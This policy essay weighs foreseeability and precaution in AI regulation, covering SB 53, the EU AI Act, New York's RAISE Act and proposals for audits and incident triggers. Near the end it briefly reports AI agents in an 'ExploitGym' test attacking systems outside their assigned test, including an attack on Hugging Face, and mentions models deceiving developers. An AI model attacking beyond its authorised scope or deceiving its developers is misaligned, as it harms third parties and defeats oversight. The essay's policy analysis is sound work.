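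Judges in negligence cases have long considered whether a harm was foreseeable, often together with the cost of a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman outside an English cricket ground. Batsmen had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, but it caught fire and damaged other ships. The judges held the ship's operator liable because the risk was real, though small, and the crew had no good reason to let the oil escape and almost nothing to lose by being careful.

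These cases show that a harm can be foreseeable even when it is quite improbable, and that calling a harm foreseeable doesn't determine what anyone has to do about it. California judges needn't read SB 53 the same way.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. For general-purpose models, it also defines *systemic risk*, which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. Under the code, developers should also consider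 where the technology is heading.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

California and the EU use foreseeability to decide which dangers a developer must consider, and New York now takes much the same approach. None of the three requires a regulator to show that a particular model is dangerous before a developer's duties begin. California's duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. These thresholds are easy to check, but they are a crude guide to danger because a smaller model with specialised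 training could be better at designing a virus than a larger one.

A crude threshold is acceptable for duties to test and report, since they place a fairly small burden on the developer of a harmless model, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. New York's original prohibition required a more demanding judgment about each model, but it would have left judges to decide when a risk that nobody can measure becomes unreasonable, and they might well have repeated the argument over benzene.

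### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

In an article in *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. They wanted governments to encourage companies to test models before release, disclose more about their safety practices and monitor harm afterwards, and they wanted legal protection for independent researchers who look for flaws.

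Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that existing evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find familiar harms easier to study than unprecedented ones.

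The tobacco example is good evidence that companies can abuse a demand for proof. It gives much less support to acting on a mere possibility, because by the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Someone who wants to regulate a danger no one has observed can't assume it will turn out like tobacco.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Most of the 15 regulatory goals that Casper and colleagues propose would help governments learn about risks, for example through incident reports, independent assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and Casper also both co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with all of it.

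If a government needed evidence that a model was dangerous before it could require anyone to test the model, it might never get the evidence. A duty to investigate therefore has to apply on weaker evidence than a duty to stop, as it did in environmental reviews.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, it may be too late to prepare. The dilemma is real for an expensive measure that is hard to undo, such as a long ban on AI research. It hardly arises for a requirement to report serious incidents, which would do little harm even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

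### Does human rights law already require action?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

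The first part of the argument is disputed. The European Commission made the same claim about the precautionary principle in 2000, but the WTO's Appellate Body had declined to decide the question in the hormones case. The second part is stronger. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private individuals and companies, if the burden isn't disproportionate. The argument therefore depends on whether extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable.

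Druzin and colleagues say the risk is generally agreed to be "non-zero", but that can't be enough, because the same is true of almost any disaster someone can describe. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century. But the question was whether such a catastrophe was *plausible*, so the result is better evidence of how many researchers took the possibility seriously than of how likely they thought it was. A court could now also consider the tests and incidents of 2026, though these bear much more directly on attacks by AI agents than on extinction.

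Climate litigation offers a partial precedent for AI cases. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. This shows that a human rights court can demand action on a long-term, worldwide danger. But the judges could rely on decades of climate research, and they left Switzerland much freedom to choose its methods. Even if an AI case succeeded, the court might not specify whether a government must require safety reports or ban superintelligence.

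Druzin and colleagues also complain that existing rules don't address the existential threat from AI. This is less true now, because California's law and the EU's code both cover loss of control, although neither sets a separate standard for extinction.

### Precautions that suit a mere possibility

The European Commission's guidance says funding research or informing the public can itself be a precautionary measure. A government that knows only that a harm is possible can therefore respond usefully without a ban. The table gives a rough guide to how its response could become stronger as the evidence does.

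| What people know | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| A harm is conceivable, and nobody has looked for it | Research, testing and incident reports |
| Tests or near misses support some steps of the scenario | Independent audits, monitoring and temporary limits |
| A model clearly has the dangerous ability | Restricted access, and release only with safeguards that work |

Like the inspection in the earlier break-even example, the cheaper measures are worth taking at much lower probabilities of disaster than a ban is. Reporting and testing can also help a government find out how likely the disaster is.

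A reporting law can miss the most useful cases. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so it might not have qualified under that category, though another category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show an increased catastrophic risk. A better rule would include near misses and require companies to report how many tests they had run, so that regulators could calculate an incident rate.

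**Audits and monitoring.** Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts check companies' safety claims, using confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. An audit can go out of date within days, so they would withdraw its conclusions automatically if an important assumption stopped being true. A major incident or a new release would lead to another review.

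A temporary measure can easily become permanent. The EU described its ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Instead, it banned the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006. The wider ban may have been right, since the danger was real enough to worry many scientists.

If a limit has an expiry date, its supporters must justify renewing it. The Commission prefers to tie such measures to the state of scientific knowledge, because research may not finish on schedule. A regulator could combine the two by setting a review date and keeping the limit after that date only if it publishes its reasons and says what research would change its mind.

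People agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. A company could promise in advance that if agents attack anything outside their assigned test, it will stop the test until someone independent has found the cause. Such a rule might have stopped the ExploitGym test after the alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Triggers also disrupt work. If 99 in 100 alerts are false alarms and each alert stops work for two days, a company will lose 198 days of work unnecessarily for every two days it needed to stop. Its managers will then be tempted to ignore the rule or change what counts as an attack. The trigger should therefore be verifiable by outsiders, and the first response should disrupt little work, such as disconnecting the agents from the internet while someone reads their records. The agreement should also specify which findings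 would allow the test to resume.
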